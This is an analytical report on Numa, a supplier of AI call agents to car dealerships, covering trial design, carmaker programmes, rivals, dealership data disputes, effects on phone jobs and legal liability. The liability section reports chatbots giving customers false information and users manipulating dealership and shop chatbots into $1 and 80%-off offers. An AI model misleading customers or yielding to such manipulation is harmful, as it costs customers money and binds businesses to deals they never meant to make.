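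J.D. Power's survey of service customers suggests a limit to what better communication can achieve. Average satisfaction was 979 when the dealership did all ten of the things J.D. Power considers most important and 632 when it did only three. The ten include meeting customers at their cars and repairing the fault properly the first time. An agent that answers quickly can help with some of them, but it can't do the repairs. The survey also compares customers with different experiences, so it doesn't show how much a particular store would gain from installing Numa.

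### A trial that would settle the matter

Hodges advises dealers to compare the results of calls handled by AI and by staff. That comparison would be unfair because employees get the harder calls, such as warranty disputes, while the agent gets oil changes. Samantha Williams, who runs the business development center at Courtesy Auto, suggests comparing the team's results before and after it starts using Numa. Her method avoids that problem, but a recall or a busy winter could still distort the comparison.

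Random assignment deals with both problems. For example, a single dealership could have its phone system randomly assign each customer's number either to Numa or to the store's usual arrangements, including voicemail at night. Assigning customers rather than individual calls would keep anyone who calls back in the same group. The dealer would count every appointment that each group kept, including those made online or with an employee. If Numa mostly books people who would have called again, the two groups will have similar numbers of visits.

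Suppose 20% of callers normally bring their cars in within a month, and the dealer wants the trial to be able to detect a rise to 22%. With the standard 5% significance level and 80% power, the trial would need about 6,500 customers in each group. The Honda store had 3,400 callers in a month, so it could recruit both groups in about four months.

A trial inside one store would still miss some effects. When Numa takes half the calls, employees have more time for the other half, so they may handle those calls better than they did before Numa. Callers in both groups also compete for the same repair bays. To measure the effect on total profit and CSI, Numa would have to assign whole dealerships at random. It could do this without refusing anyone by randomly choosing which new customers' stores get the software now and which wait six months.

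The main result should be gross profit from service and parts, minus Numa's fees. The trial should also count kept appointments at six months and follow customers for another year to see whether they return. Once the later stores have the software, repeat visits will show only whether starting earlier helped, so having those stores wait longer would give a clearer answer. Every store should stay in its original group for the analysis, even if it cancels, because leaving out dissatisfied stores would make the software look better than it is. Numa should publish the plan before it sees any results. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) registered an analysis plan for the interview experiment in *Voice AI and Job Interviews*.

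The number of dealerships needed for a test depends on the size of the effect. Suppose growth in service revenue varies between dealerships with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is a guess. Detecting a 3-point gain would then take about 175 dealerships in each group. About a dozen in each group would be enough to detect the claimed 12% gain. Numa added roughly 40 dealerships a month between January 2025 and April 2026, so it could test that claim on one month's new customers.

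## What do carmakers, software suppliers and rivals mean for Numa's prospects?

Numa sells to dealerships, but other companies strongly influence whether it succeeds. Carmakers can steer their dealers towards Numa's software. Suppliers of dealer management systems (DMS) control the records Numa's agents need, and some of these suppliers sell agents too. Numa has at least half a dozen direct rivals, several of which raised money this year.

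### What a carmaker's approval is worth

Numa is part of programmes at General Motors, Stellantis and FordDirect, a joint venture of Ford and its franchised dealers. *Numa vs The typical Voice AI* (Gregorius, 2026), a comparison on Numa's own site, also lists BMW.

| Programme | What it gives dealers | Stores using Numa | Stores within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | Support money they can spend on Numa, and sign-up through GM's portal | 240+ | Not stated |
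| FordDirect | Numa's full platform, offered by a company that already supplies their marketing and customer data | 170+ | 3,000+ |
| Stellantis | Numa as an approved supplier in the carmaker's portal | Not stated | About 3,000 |

GM's In-Market Retail programme (iMR) is the most valuable of these because GM dealers can spend its funds with approved suppliers. Numa is approved as both a "turnkey" vendor and a parts vendor, so dealers can use the money for its sales and service products. Numa doesn't state how much of the bill the funds cover, and spending them on Numa leaves dealers less for other approved products.

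The GM stores don't seem to be heavy users yet. Numa reports 138,000 service appointments across them, or about 575 per store, compared with more than 4 million across all 1,500 of its customers, or about 2,700 each. GM stores may have joined later than others, or Numa may count the two totals differently.

FordDirect chose Numa in August 2026. Popa describes Numa as FordDirect's AI vendor, but Numa's own announcement describes it as "a strategic AI vendor", and FordDirect's chief executive, Chris Thornton, welcomes it to a "lineup" of service products. The 170 Ford and Lincoln stores already using Numa were about 6% of the two brands' total. Numa had just over 1,300 customers at the time. If all of them were American, that was 7% or 8% of US franchised stores, close to its share of Ford and Lincoln stores.

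Stellantis added Numa to its MarketCenter portal in October 2025, according to a YesPress timeline. More than a year later, Numa hasn't said publicly how many Stellantis stores use it, although it gives figures for GM and Ford. That may mean the number is small.

Popa calls the Ford and Stellantis stores "open doors, not signed customers". Numa still has to persuade each owner. If one in ten of the roughly 6,000 stores were customers, Numa would have 600 there, 430 more than the 170 it already had at Ford. Those 430 would be about a seventh of the 3,000 extra dealerships, each paying $2,800 a month, that Numa would need to triple its investors' money.

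Carmakers also approve Numa's competitors. Podium, which sells messaging software and AI agents to many kinds of local business, is in FordDirect's programme too, and offers Ford and Lincoln dealers "exclusive pricing". Numa announced no such discount. In July 2026 GM approved a website chat agent from Impel (2026), and dealers can also use iMR money to pay for it. Impel was already GM's exclusive supplier of digital merchandising, the photos and descriptions that present cars online.

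Approval still helps Numa compete with startups that don't have it, because a GM dealer would have to pay full price for their products. But it gives Numa little protection from Podium or Impel, and a carmaker can add another supplier at any time.

### When the supplier is also a competitor

Numa's agents depend on connections to each store's DMS and scheduler. In 2024, Numa added connections to Reynolds and Reynolds, Tekion, PBS Systems and DealerBuilt, according to its announcement the following January. When it connected its Appointment Agent to Tekion's scheduler in March 2026, Numa said Tekion's system supports "both Tekion-built capabilities and trusted third-party solutions".

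Three months later, Tekion launched more agents of its own. Zulovich (2026), in *Tekion deploys 4 new additions to agentic AI suite*, lists them:

- Salesperson AI replies to prospective buyers with prices, availability and vehicle details.
- F&I Manager AI is for the finance and insurance office.
- Accounts Payable AI is for the bills a dealership owes.
- T1 Pro is a single interface that coordinates the other agents, recommends next steps and helps staff carry them out.

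Tekion already had Scheduler AI, Service AI and Technician AI. Its products now overlap with most of what Numa sells, and T1 Pro resembles the "AI COO" that Roumeliotis has promised every general manager.

Tekion has some advantages at stores that run its DMS. Its agents work inside the system where employees enter the records, so they don't depend on an outside connection that can break or lag. Tekion can also include an agent in the price of the DMS, which would make Numa's separate bill harder to justify. But Tekion's tools are of little use to a store that runs CDK or Reynolds. A dealer group with three different systems may prefer one agent that works with all of them, which Numa can offer.

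Tekion also has a reason to keep Numa connected, because some dealers would hesitate to buy a DMS that didn't work with their other software. Tekion is therefore more likely to put Numa at a disadvantage than to cut it off. It could, for example, raise access fees or give new features to its own agents first. A hypothetical access fee of $200 a month per store would take 18% of a $1,100 monthly bill but only 7% of a $2,800 one, so Numa would be less exposed to such fees if its customers bought more products.

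Smaller DMS suppliers can enter the market without building an agent. DealerBuilt's *product terms* include an AI service for inbound calls at 33 to 66 cents per call, depending on volume. DealerBuilt also resells an AI assistant from Conversica. A supplier like this could offer its dealers Numa's agents or a rival's, and it has more bargaining power than either company in negotiating the terms.

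### The long fight over dealership data

Dealers and DMS suppliers have fought for years over who controls access to these records. Dealers regard the data as theirs, and many used to give their login details to outside companies that copied the data for use in other software. Reynolds blocked this practice first. CDK tolerated it for longer but began to close its system in 2015. Both companies said they restricted access for security reasons. Software suppliers then had to buy access through the DMS companies' connection programmes, and they complained of steep price increases.

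In 2017 Authenticom, which collected data for dealers, sued CDK and Reynolds in federal court, alleging that they had agreed in 2015 to shut out companies like it. A judge in Wisconsin ordered them to restore Authenticom's access while the case continued, but an appeals court overturned the order that November because the order did more than undo the alleged agreement. Dealers and software suppliers also brought class actions. Reynolds settled with the dealers for $29.5 million in 2018. In 2024 CDK agreed to pay $100 million to dealers and $630 million to software suppliers, without admitting wrongdoing.

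The size of the CDK settlement shows how much money is at stake in access fees, but a settlement doesn't set a rule for what a DMS supplier can charge the next startup. A 2019 Arizona law goes further, barring DMS suppliers from blocking companies a dealer has authorised or charging them more than the direct cost of access. CDK and Reynolds challenged the law, and a federal appeals court refused to suspend it in 2021. Where no such law applies, access depends largely on contracts. Tekion has sought access too. In December 2024 it sued CDK, alleging that CDK obstructed dealers who wanted to move their data to Tekion.

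Numa connects to both CDK and Reynolds today, so the dispute is not stopping it from working. It hasn't disclosed what it pays for these connections or how much notice the suppliers must give before changing the terms. The security concerns are also real, since hackers forced CDK to shut down its systems in June 2024 and thousands of dealerships went back to paper for days. During the shutdown, an AI agent at one of those dealerships could have answered the phone but couldn't have looked up a repair.

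### Who else wants to answer the phone

The most recent funding has gone to young companies whose products look much like Numa's original one. Larronda (2026), in *Flai, startup de IA creada por uruguayos en San Francisco*, reported Flai's $27 million Series A in October. Zulovich covered the STELLA round in August. Auto Remarketing covered earlier rounds in *Toma secures $17 million in funding to build AI agents for dealerships* and *Mia Labs gets $20 million boost for its AI conversational platform*. The companies themselves supplied the customer counts below.

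| Company | What it sells | Customers | Latest funding, or other backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flai | Agents for service and sales calls, texts and recall campaigns | Not stated | $27 million, October 2026: Base10, First Round, Toyota Ventures |
| STELLA Automotive AI | Call answering, service booking and follow-up | Not stated | $22.1 million, August 2026: led by Maroone USA |
| Mia Labs | Agents for calls and texts in sales, service and reception | More than half of the ten largest US dealer groups | $20 million, January 2026: led by Permanent Capital Ventures, with Norwest |
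| Toma | Agents for calls, sales leads and bookings | Not stated | $17 million, June 2025: led by Andreessen Horowitz, with Y Combinator and Holman |
| Podium | AI "employee" that answers leads and books visits | 1,800 dealers using its AI | Place in FordDirect's programme |
| Impel | Chat, marketing, sales and service AI, and online vehicle displays | 8,000+ retailers and carmakers | GM approval |
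| Tekion | DMS with its own agents | Not stated | Controls the records and the scheduler |
| DealerBuilt | DMS with AI call tools and a resold assistant | Not stated | Controls the records |

These figures are not directly comparable. STELLA's $22.1 million includes convertible notes, which are loans that turned into shares, so it received less than that in new cash. Impel's count covers carmakers and other retailers in 51 countries, and many of these customers may not use its agents. Numa's $45 million is still the largest round among companies that mainly sell AI agents to dealerships.

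Some of the investors could also become customers or help find others. Maroone USA and Holman both own dealerships. Toyota Ventures belongs to a carmaker, although Longo Toyota is one of Numa's best-known customers. Yossi Levi, who founded the news outlet Car Dealership Guy, invested in Toma, so he has a financial interest when the outlet covers Numa or its rivals.

Toma's own comparison of the market covers several other companies. Pam reports more than 800 dealers. myKaarma, which sells service software, reports more than 2,000 stores and endorsements from Ford and BMW, whose programmes also include Numa. ShortLoop charges from $890 a month, and Gregorius says Numa's call answering costs about the same as a typical rival's. If ShortLoop is typical, a store that buys only call answering probably pays Numa about the $1,100 estimated earlier, so Numa has to sell it other products to reach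 $2,800.

Numa also sued Dream Lab AI in June 2026 and Flai in July, according to GreyB's *NumberAI, Inc. v. Dream Lab AI, Inc* and *NumberAI, Inc. v. Flai Technologies Inc*. Both suits are in federal court in Delaware and allege infringement of the same two patents. A win could force Flai to pay Numa or change its product. But defendants usually respond by challenging the patents' validity, so Numa could also lose the patents. Flai closed its $27 million round eleven weeks after Numa sued it, which suggests that its investors considered the risk acceptable.

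### Why a specialist might keep its lead

Mir Arif of Blue Cloud Ventures, which led Numa's round, called car dealerships "a massive niche" in an interview with Grigera Naón. Such a market is attractive because it is large enough to support a valuable company but has enough odd rules and old software to put off general technology companies. Amble, Moore and Zhou (2025) made a similar case in *Investing in Toma* when Andreessen Horowitz invested in Numa's rival Toma, citing 18,000 franchised dealerships and more than 270 million repair orders a year. That is a good reason to invest in the market, but it doesn't favour Numa over Toma.

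The argument for Numa in particular rests on four things it has built up.

Numa spent years building its integrations, each of which has to handle different records and booking rules. A new company can connect to one DMS quickly, but it needs many connections to serve large dealer groups. Numa also has to keep its older connections working when suppliers update their software, so its experience gives it some advantage.

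Carmaker approvals also take time to get. They are most useful at stores that already wanted an AI agent and were choosing between two similar ones.

Numa also says its record of more than 1 billion calls gives its AI a "depth of context" that makes it "dealership-specific rather than generic". The total includes texts and chats, but it is still a lot of material on how drivers describe faults, when they hang up and which replies lead to a booking. The benefit probably shrinks as the collection grows, because after the first million calls about oil changes, further ones add little. Other companies make the same argument. Podium cites ten years of car industry data, and Impel counts 40 billion "shopper interactions", which must include much briefer contacts than a phone call.

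The most persuasive of the four is the customer record that all of Numa's agents share. A store that bought each agent from a different company would have to connect them itself. Over time the record also collects texts, notes and complaints that aren't in the DMS, and a dealer who left Numa would want to take them along.

This advantage grows as a store uses more of Numa's products. Replacing the agent that answers the phone affects callers for a few days, but replacing SocketTime, the workshop software Numa bought in August, means retraining every technician and advisor.

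### Why it might not

Flai's history suggests that entering this market has become easy. Its founders had the idea when one of them, Ari Polakof, spent 30 minutes on hold trying to book a service appointment, according to *Flai*, a profile of the company by the startup programme Y Combinator. They visited ten dealerships that weekend and signed up their first customer a few days later. The profile lists 12 employees, compared with about 160 at Numa. Flai says a dealer can switch its agent on "in an afternoon".

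A team that small can build a working agent because it doesn't have to create the speech and language technology. OpenAI and other companies rent out models that hold a conversation, and Vapi, which raised $50 million in May 2026, sells developers the tools to turn such models into phone agents. When those models improve, Numa's agents can get better, but so can its rivals'. Having a better voice than its rivals might have won Numa customers in 2024 but is unlikely to win many in 2027.

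Connections to dealership data may become easier to buy too. *QoreAI launches unified dealership data platform, adds Lokam.ai as application partner* (Overby, 2026) describes a platform meant to put a dealership's data in one place, with a young AI company as its first partner. If dealers adopt platforms like this, a new rival could make one connection instead of building a dozen. It would still need permission to write bookings, and the DMS suppliers could object.

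Numa itself argues that switching is easy. Gregorius says that moving to Numa from another voice agent "typically takes a few days" because both use the same schedulers and DMS products. He also concedes that either product will do for a store that only wants its phones answered. But these facts also make it easy to leave Numa, which, with 1,500 dealerships, has more customers to lose than Flai does.

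Gregorius says rivals don't offer the rest of Numa's package. He marks heat case detection, escalation to managers and tools for service advisors as "not available" from the typical competitor, which he doesn't name. But Toma, one of the better-funded rivals, advertises frustration detection and follow-up alerts, so at least part of his list is wrong about Toma. Tekion has agents for several departments, and both Impel and Numa call their product an AI operating system for car dealers. Companies can copy features within months, and those that already have the dealership's data are the most able to do so.

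### What renewals would reveal

Renewal rates would be better evidence in this argument than customer counts. The table shows how long a typical store would stay with Numa at four renewal rates, and how much it would pay in total at $2,800 a month. It assumes that the rate and the price never change.

| Stores renewing each year | Average stay | Total paid per store | Stores lost per year, out of 1,500 |
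|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 years | $672,000 | 75 |
| 90% | 10 years | $336,000 | 150 |
| 80% | 5 years | $168,000 | 300 |
| 70% | 3.3 years | $112,000 | 450 |

Numa's valuation is about $333,000 per dealership. At a 90% renewal rate, its current customers would eventually pay about that much, but Numa would have to wait ten years for the money and cover its costs out of it. At an 80% rate, they would pay half as much, and the valuation would depend mostly on dealerships Numa hasn't signed or products its customers haven't bought.

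Numa has not published a renewal rate, and even a perfect one would need to be read alongside how long customers had been signed up. Zulovich (2026), in *Lokam.ai hires new sales director*, reports that the small rival claimed, nine months after its launch, to be growing by 45% a month and to have lost no customers. If its customer base grew that fast, two-thirds of its customers had joined in the previous three months. Most of those had had little time to become dissatisfied, and any customer with a one-year contract had not yet had to decide whether to renew.

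Numa has been selling to dealerships long enough to produce better evidence. It could report how many of the roughly 600 stores it had in October 2024 are still customers, and what they pay now compared with then. It could also report these figures separately for stores that use only the phone agent and stores that use several products. If phone-only stores renew almost as often as the others, dealers value the agent itself. If only the stores with several products stay, the shared record is the main reason they do, and rivals will easily win over stores that buy just call answering.

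Since Tekion's June launch, dealers on its DMS have been able to choose between Numa and Tekion's built-in agents, while Numa's customers on other systems have different alternatives. Numa could compare the two groups' renewal rates before and after the launch. If the rates stayed close through 2027, that would be good evidence that a specialist can compete with a supplier that owns the data. A drop among Tekion dealers would suggest that Numa could also lose customers on CDK and Reynolds systems if those companies promoted their own agents as heavily.

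## What happens to the people who answer the phones?

Numa's agents take over work that receptionists, service advisors and business development center (BDC) staff do now. An agent can save advisors time without replacing them because calls are only part of their job, but calls are most of what a BDC does.

### How many people do this work?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs at all car dealers, including those that sell only used cars. It has no category for BDC staff, but it probably counts most of them as customer service representatives. The table compares the bureau's figures for May 2020 and May 2023.

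| Job at US car dealers | May 2020 | May 2023 | Average pay, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 31,530 | 42,300 | $41,670 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 20,750 | 23,070 | $32,730 |
| Switchboard operators | 1,380 | 680 | $31,880 |

The number of customer service representatives at car dealers rose 34% in three years, while dealers' total employment rose about 6%. Dealers were therefore adding phone staff quickly before Numa launched its Appointment Agent in January 2025. Switchboard jobs had already halved. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects them to fall another 26% nationally by 2035 and links the decline to automated phone systems, according to TechInformed.

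Together these jobs made up about 5% of dealership employment in 2023, or three or four people at a franchised store with the average 65 employees. The figure excludes the staff of outsourced BDCs, who work for other companies.

Service advisors earn far more. Their pay averaged $96,561 in 2024, according to NADA, partly because many earn commission on the repairs they sell. Even so, their annual turnover was 43%. BDC jobs seem to turn over faster. Hodges puts the average stay at 8 to 14 months in *Synchronizing your BDC with AI*. If the average is a year, a four-person BDC has to hire about four people annually to stay the same size. A manager who stopped hiring would lose half the team in about eight months without dismissing anyone.

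### Does Numa reduce headcount?

Numa has given dealers several answers.

| Source | Claim | What happens to jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Hodges's buyer's guide | Most dealer groups keep BDC headcount flat and use AI to handle growth | Fewer future hires |
| Hodges's article on BDCs | AI handled 71% of inbound calls at a 22-store group with the same BDC headcount | Staff move to harder work |
| Team Gillman case study | The group used AI agents to "reduce headcount" | Nobody replaces employees who leave |
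| Moran, on a Chrysler dealership | The store would otherwise need two more people | Two hires avoided |
| Numa's GM page | A dealer group saved thousands of dollars a month on an outsourced BDC | Less work for the contractor |
| Numa's GM page | Each store saves $11,000 a month | Not stated |

Most of these claims can be true at once, because a store can keep its headcount flat while cancelling a contract or leaving new positions unfilled. The $11,000 in monthly savings is harder to reconcile with the claim that most teams stay the same size. Moran puts the full cost of two BDC employees at $90,000 to $110,000 a year, so $132,000 a year would pay for 2.4 to 2.9 of them. If all the savings came from phone staff, Numa's 1,500 dealerships would employ roughly 3,600 to 4,400 fewer people than they would without the software. Numa doesn't explain how much of the savings comes from wages, contractors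 or avoided hires.

Numa also has reason to stress different things to managers and owners. Hodges wrote the buyer's guide for service directors and BDC managers, who may not want to buy software that shrinks their own teams. Owners are more likely to welcome a lower wage bill.

Team Gillman, a seven-store group based in Houston, is the clearest example of the conflict. Marla Cardenas, who oversees its BDC, says some employees left as the department grew and didn't need to be replaced, and she gives Numa much of the credit. But Numa doesn't state how many people worked there before or after, so "reduced headcount" in the case study's title could mean a smaller team or one that grew more slowly. The summary in a Numa list of case studies says "reducing costs" instead.

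Numa does give figures for the 1,203 return calls mentioned earlier, which led to 190 appointments. If an employee would have spent five minutes on each call, they would have taken about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's time. If the calls came in over a month, which Numa doesn't say, the software saved a little more than half a job across seven stores. Return calls alone cannot explain a large staff cut, though the software probably saved more time by answering other calls and texts.

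The software can also create work. An older version of the Numa case study quotes a sales consultant whose store hired a "BDC backup" to answer messages in Numa's sales inbox. The new employee was selling an average of 15 cars a month.

Dealerships also cancel BDC contracts for reasons other than AI. A service director at Michael's Subaru of Bellevue told Numa that before he bought its product, he paid an outsourced BDC about $4,000 a month and dropped it after three months because its mistakes made work for his staff.

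Hodges says stores that replaced their whole BDC with AI handled easy calls well and hard ones badly. Customer satisfaction fell, and managers gave up on the software. He doesn't name the stores, but his account fits the limits of voice agents described earlier. Full replacement is therefore unlikely for now, though a store can still cut two of its four BDC jobs.

### What has happened in other customer service jobs?

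The best-known study of AI in customer service, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), found that AI helped workers. It followed 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare employees who had the tool with those still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies, and the employees decided what to send.

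Employees resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and gave better answers, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that customers were more positive and employees were more likely to stay.

Numa's Smart Inbox is the product most like the tool in the study, because it drafts replies for staff to check. The Appointment Agent handles the whole call itself, so the 15% gain is weak evidence of its effect on jobs. The study also measured only how much workers got done, not how many people the company later hired.

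Payroll records are less encouraging about hiring. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an analysis of such records by Brynjolfsson and other colleagues, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. The 19% is a gap between groups of occupations, not the share of young staff who were dismissed, and the exposed group includes many jobs besides customer service. The paper separately tracks how young people enter and leave these jobs, which matters because employment can fall just because companies hire less.

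The number of customer service representatives in the United States also fell, by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to BLS data in the Daily Herald. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that job postings in the field were about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall were above it. Pay growth had also stalled. AI is probably not the only cause, since companies were also moving support work abroad and getting customers to use websites instead.

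The official forecast is much milder. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects that customer service jobs will fall 5.3% between 2025 and 2035, barely more than they fell in that single year, and that receptionist jobs will fall 1.7%. But BLS assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It explains in *Employment Projections* (2026) that it has no data on how AI will affect productivity in different industries and adjusts for new technology only when the evidence is convincing, so the 5.3% is more likely to be too low than too high.

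### Why can the same software help workers and replace them?

Whether a store needs fewer people depends on how many calls the agent resolves, how long the remaining calls take and what the manager does with the time saved. Suppose a store gets 5,000 calls and messages a month. Its four BDC employees handle 1,000 each, and the other 1,000 go unanswered. The store installs an agent that resolves 60% of all calls and messages, the bottom of the 60% to 80% range that Hodges gives for well-configured systems.

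| What happens to the other 2,000 calls and messages | BDC employees needed |
|---|---|
| They take as long as the average one did before | 2 |
| They are harder and take 50% longer | 3 |
| They take 50% longer, and the store adds one person's worth of follow-up calls | 4 |

In all three cases the agent does the same work. It also answers customers who used to get no answer, so some of its work doesn't replace anyone's. The software will first improve service at stores that miss many calls, while stores that already answer nearly every call have to get more of their savings from staff time.

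Hodges also reports that dealer groups find their teams two to three times as effective with Numa. If that were true, a store would need two to three times as much work to keep its whole team busy. Follow-up calls about declined repairs could fill some of that time, but Numa also sells an agent for those.

Job openings elsewhere show the same split between helping workers and replacing them. Goldman Sachs economists quoted in the Daily Herald found that openings had fallen below pre-pandemic levels in occupations where AI can substitute for workers, and had fallen more gradually where it mainly assists them.

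Employees who stay may have a different job. Numa's agents handle calls about oil changes and leave employees to deal with billing disputes and customers whose cars have been in the shop for six days. Hodges says this makes the work better, and it may for someone who was tired of answering the same question 40 times a day. But easy calls give people a break between difficult ones, and a BDC salary of about $42,000 isn't much for handling complaints all day.

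### Scoring every call

Before AI, managers could check only some of their employees' calls. CallRevu, which monitors calls for dealerships, had people listen to recordings and write down details such as the appointment time and type of vehicle. "There were inevitably calls we just couldn't monitor," one of its executives told Microsoft.

Numa's Call Intelligence Agent removes that limit by scoring the calls automatically, and it suggests how employees could handle similar situations. Numa says managers also get automated scores of "team effectiveness". Shang describes a dashboard for dealer groups that shows response times by department and how many callbacks each advisor still owes. In Numa's Ford example, reminders go to more senior managers if nobody deals with an unhappy customer.

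This makes customers less likely to be left waiting because an advisor forgot to call. It can also help employees. A recording can show that an advisor warned the customer about the price, and a manager who sees 15 open callbacks may realise that the advisor has too much work.

Research on electronic monitoring at work, most of it older than these tools, has generally found that monitoring raises stress somewhat and does not reliably improve performance. Employees tend to accept monitoring more readily when managers explain what they record and use it for coaching instead of discipline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found gains among newer workers, which suggests that good advice from software can help people learn. But their assistant gave advice during the conversation, while a score after the call mainly tells employees how they did.

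The scores also become harder to compare once an agent takes the easy calls. Suppose employees average 90 points on routine calls and 70 on difficult ones, and 60% of calls are routine. Their overall average is 82. If the agent takes all the routine calls, the average falls to 70 although nobody is doing worse. If pay is tied to the score, employees would then earn less for work of the same quality. To avoid this, managers should compare calls of the same type and let employees challenge a score or a faulty transcript.

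### Which dealerships will cut phone jobs?

Large groups with a central BDC are the most likely to reduce staff. A 15% gain in productivity, like the one in the customer support study, saves less than half of one person's work in a three-person team, so a store can't easily cut a position. In a team of 24, it saves the work of about three people. Numa's *Norm Reeves streamlines customer operations and accelerates growth* describes a central BDC of that size, which serves more than ten stores, and reports that inbound calls fell by up to 30% at some of them.

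These groups can also give their staff other work. Numa's *Mike Rezi Nissan Atlanta's BDC Was Running on a Desk Phone Workaround* credits spare BDC capacity for 31,389 outbound messages in 13 weeks, a 37% increase.

| Type of dealership | Likely result | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Store where a receptionist and advisors answer the phone | Fewer interruptions and few job losses, because somebody still has to greet visitors | Receptionist's paid hours |
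| Store with a small BDC | The team shrinks only when someone leaves | Vacancies the store doesn't fill |
| Store with an outsourced BDC | A smaller contract or none | Monthly payments to the contractor |
| Group with a central BDC | Fewer staff or more outbound calls | BDC staff per store |
| Growing group | The same team covers more stores | BDC staff per 1,000 repair orders |

Team Gillman belongs in the last row because it was building two more stores. In most of these cases, the people who lose out are job seekers or contractors' employees, so a dealer can truthfully say that nobody lost their job because of AI.

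Service advisors face less risk because they inspect cars with customers and sell repairs. Numa claims in its answers on SourceForge that it raises repair sales per advisor by more than 35%. But that figure would rise if advisors sold more or if the store employed fewer of them, so Numa should publish the number of advisors alongside it.

NADA, the dealers' association, is well placed to find out what is happening to phone staff. The 2026 edition of its *Dealership Workforce Study* uses more than 253,000 payroll records and covers over 60 job titles. Many stores take part every year, including 1,713 that contributed both 2023 and 2024 data. If NADA asked stores when they installed an AI agent and what they spend on outsourced BDCs, it could compare phone staff at stores with and without an agent.

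## Who is responsible when an agent errs, records a call or phones a customer?

A dealership is usually responsible when an employee gives a customer wrong information, and courts have begun to apply the same rule to software. The law on recorded calls is less settled, because a caller may also be able to sue the company that supplies the AI.

### When a wrong answer binds the dealership

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a man flying to his grandmother's funeral that he could claim a reduced fare after buying his ticket. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

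The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, this requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, and a customer who lost money by relying on it. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) puts the damages for negligence at C$650.88. The tribunal also held that customers don't have to check a chatbot's answer against another page of the same site, The Decoder reported. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply easily to a driver who pays for a repair because an agent wrongly said the warranty had expired.

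A German appeal court in Hamm reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. A cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot, which booked appointments and answered questions, gave two of the clinic's doctors specialist titles they didn't hold. The court ordered the clinic to stop, but the judgment was not yet final when Eckert (2026) described it in *Liability for AI* in June. The judges rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

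In a famous incident in December 2023, a visitor to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, got its chatbot to "agree" to sell a new Tahoe for $1. The visitor didn't get the car, and no court ruled on the matter. A court is unlikely to enforce such a price, although The Decoder suggested that one might, "however absurd" the price. A contract needs an offer that a reasonable person would take seriously, and someone who has tricked a chatbot into a $1 price knows the dealer doesn't mean it.

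A believable mistake is more dangerous because of the rule of apparent authority. Under this rule, a business can be bound by a promise its representative had no permission to make, if the business led the customer to believe the representative could make it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the rule to a case in which a customer persuaded a shop's chatbot to offer an 80% discount. The chatbot issued a coupon code, but the shop's system rejected it, and the owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. Most US states also have electronic-transactions laws under which software can form a contract without anyone reviewing it, so a dealer can't get out of a deal just because no employee saw it.

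If an agent offers the used Honda Pilot from Numa's sample call at $31,400 instead of $33,400, the buyer has no reason to doubt the price. But a price quoted over the phone will rarely oblige the dealer to sell, because US law generally requires a signed record for a sale of goods worth $500 or more, and car buyers sign a contract at the dealership. A written chat is riskier for the dealer because it leaves a record. The buyer may also have a claim for misrepresentation or deceptive advertising, for example after driving two hours to see the car.

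A Chinese court, by contrast, held that AI cannot make a binding offer because it "lacks the capacity for civil rights", according to City News Service. A chatbot had told a user it would pay him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong, and the answer was wrong. The ruling would help a US dealer very little, because that chatbot offered money for its own mistakes, while a dealership's agent quotes prices for things the dealership sells.

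The most expensive error may be wrong safety advice. If an agent tells the driver with grinding brakes that the car is safe until Thursday and the driver crashes, the dealership could face an injury claim. Numa's terms provide the service "as is" and exclude damages for personal injury. They also bar Numa and the dealer from making contracts in each other's name, but a caller who never agreed to those terms can still argue that the agent spoke for the dealership.

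### Who is listening to the call?

Federal law lets a business record a call if one participant consents, and the business can be that participant. About a dozen states require everyone's consent. Most of the lawsuits over AI rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which the state adopted in 1967 to criminalise wiretapping and eavesdropping, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690* (2026) recounts. Callers can sue under it for at least $5,000 per violation without proving harm, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2025).

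Section 631 of the law covers intercepting a communication in transit, section 632 covers recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and section 632.7 covers recording calls on mobile and cordless phones.

A participant in a conversation can't violate section 631 by listening to it, so the AI supplier's liability depends largely on whether it counts as part of the dealership or as a third party. Judges have used two tests. Under the extension test, the supplier counts as part of the dealership, like a tape recorder the dealership has switched on, unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Under the capability test, the supplier is a third party if it *could* use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

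In February 2025 a federal judge in *Ambriz v. Google* applied the capability test to Google's call-centre AI and let the callers' claims proceed, as Goodwin (2025) and ZwillGen explain. The case closest to Numa's business followed in August. Eliza Taylor had phoned a Domino's in California, and ConverseNow's AI agent took her order, address and card number. She believed she was dealing only with Domino's. ConverseNow argued that it was only a tool for the restaurant. The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) rejected that argument because ConverseNow had said on its website and in its privacy policy that it used calls to improve its products.

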